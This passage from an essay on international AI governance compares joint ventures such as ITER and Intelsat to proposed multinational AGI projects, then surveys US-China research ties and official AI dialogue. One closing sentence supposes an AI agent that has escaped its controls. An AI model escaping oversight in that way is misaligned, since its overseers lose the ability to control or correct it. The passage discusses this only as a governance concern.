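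Joint projects between governments have had mixed results. Several governments set up the European weather centre in 1975, and its forecasts are now better than the American ones. But weather services are not commercial rivals, and a good forecast for France does not harm Germany. Members of ITER, the international fusion project, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped for a first test in 2016, but they now expect research to begin in 2034. An AI laboratory that took ten years to settle who would host it and who would supply the parts would start too late to be useful. Its members would also compete to use its discoveries, and each new member would be another place from which secrets could leak.

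Other proposals include the leading country. Forethought's researchers have suggested modeling a multinational AGI project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies formed in 1964. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, so the United States kept control while its allies got a share of the company and the use of its satellites. When France and Germany later asked the United States to launch their own communications satellites, it insisted that they not compete with Intelsat. That strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. A similar AGI project might give its junior members profits and a vote but leave them unable to continue the work alone.

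The strongest reason for partner countries to accept those terms is that they could otherwise be excluded from AGI altogether. Amodei's entente offers members chips and protection but not a place in the laboratory, so even a minority vote in an Intelsat-style project would be an improvement. But it is hard to explain why the United States would grant that vote. In 1943 Britain had scientists whom Los Alamos wanted, and a coalition would likewise have its best chance while the United States still needed its members' researchers, factories or electricity. That chance may not last if AI takes over the research.

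The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Every other developer would have to stay below a compute limit. This would end the race if it worked, but it would need the consent of both the US and China and a way to detect cheating, so middle powers could not set it up on their own.

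### Cooperation between the rivals

American and Chinese researchers still work together more than their governments' language would suggest. Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index found that joint papers between the two countries had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and outnumbered those of any other pair of countries, though growth had slowed to about 2% in 2021. WIRED found that 141 of more than 5,000 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, about 3%, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions.

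These collaborations are few, and they seldom involve the secret work of frontier laboratories, but they spread tacit knowledge that reading each other's papers does not. The boycott of German scientists after 1918 suggests that ending them would harm good scientists on both sides. The American investigations of scientists with Chinese links show that a government can discourage collaboration without banning it.

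Official cooperation has a narrower aim. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Reuters reported that China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. Neither government promised to share models, chips or training methods.

Even so, the two countries have information worth exchanging. Chan argued in April for shared safety protocols and channels of communication, partly because a criminal could split a dangerous task between American and Chinese models so that neither company saw the whole task. Each side could warn the other about suspicious use without explaining how it trains its systems. A warning about an AI agent that has escaped its controls would be useful to both, whichever country was ahead. An agreement to slow down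 would need more than an incident channel, which gives neither government the right to inspect the other's laboratories.
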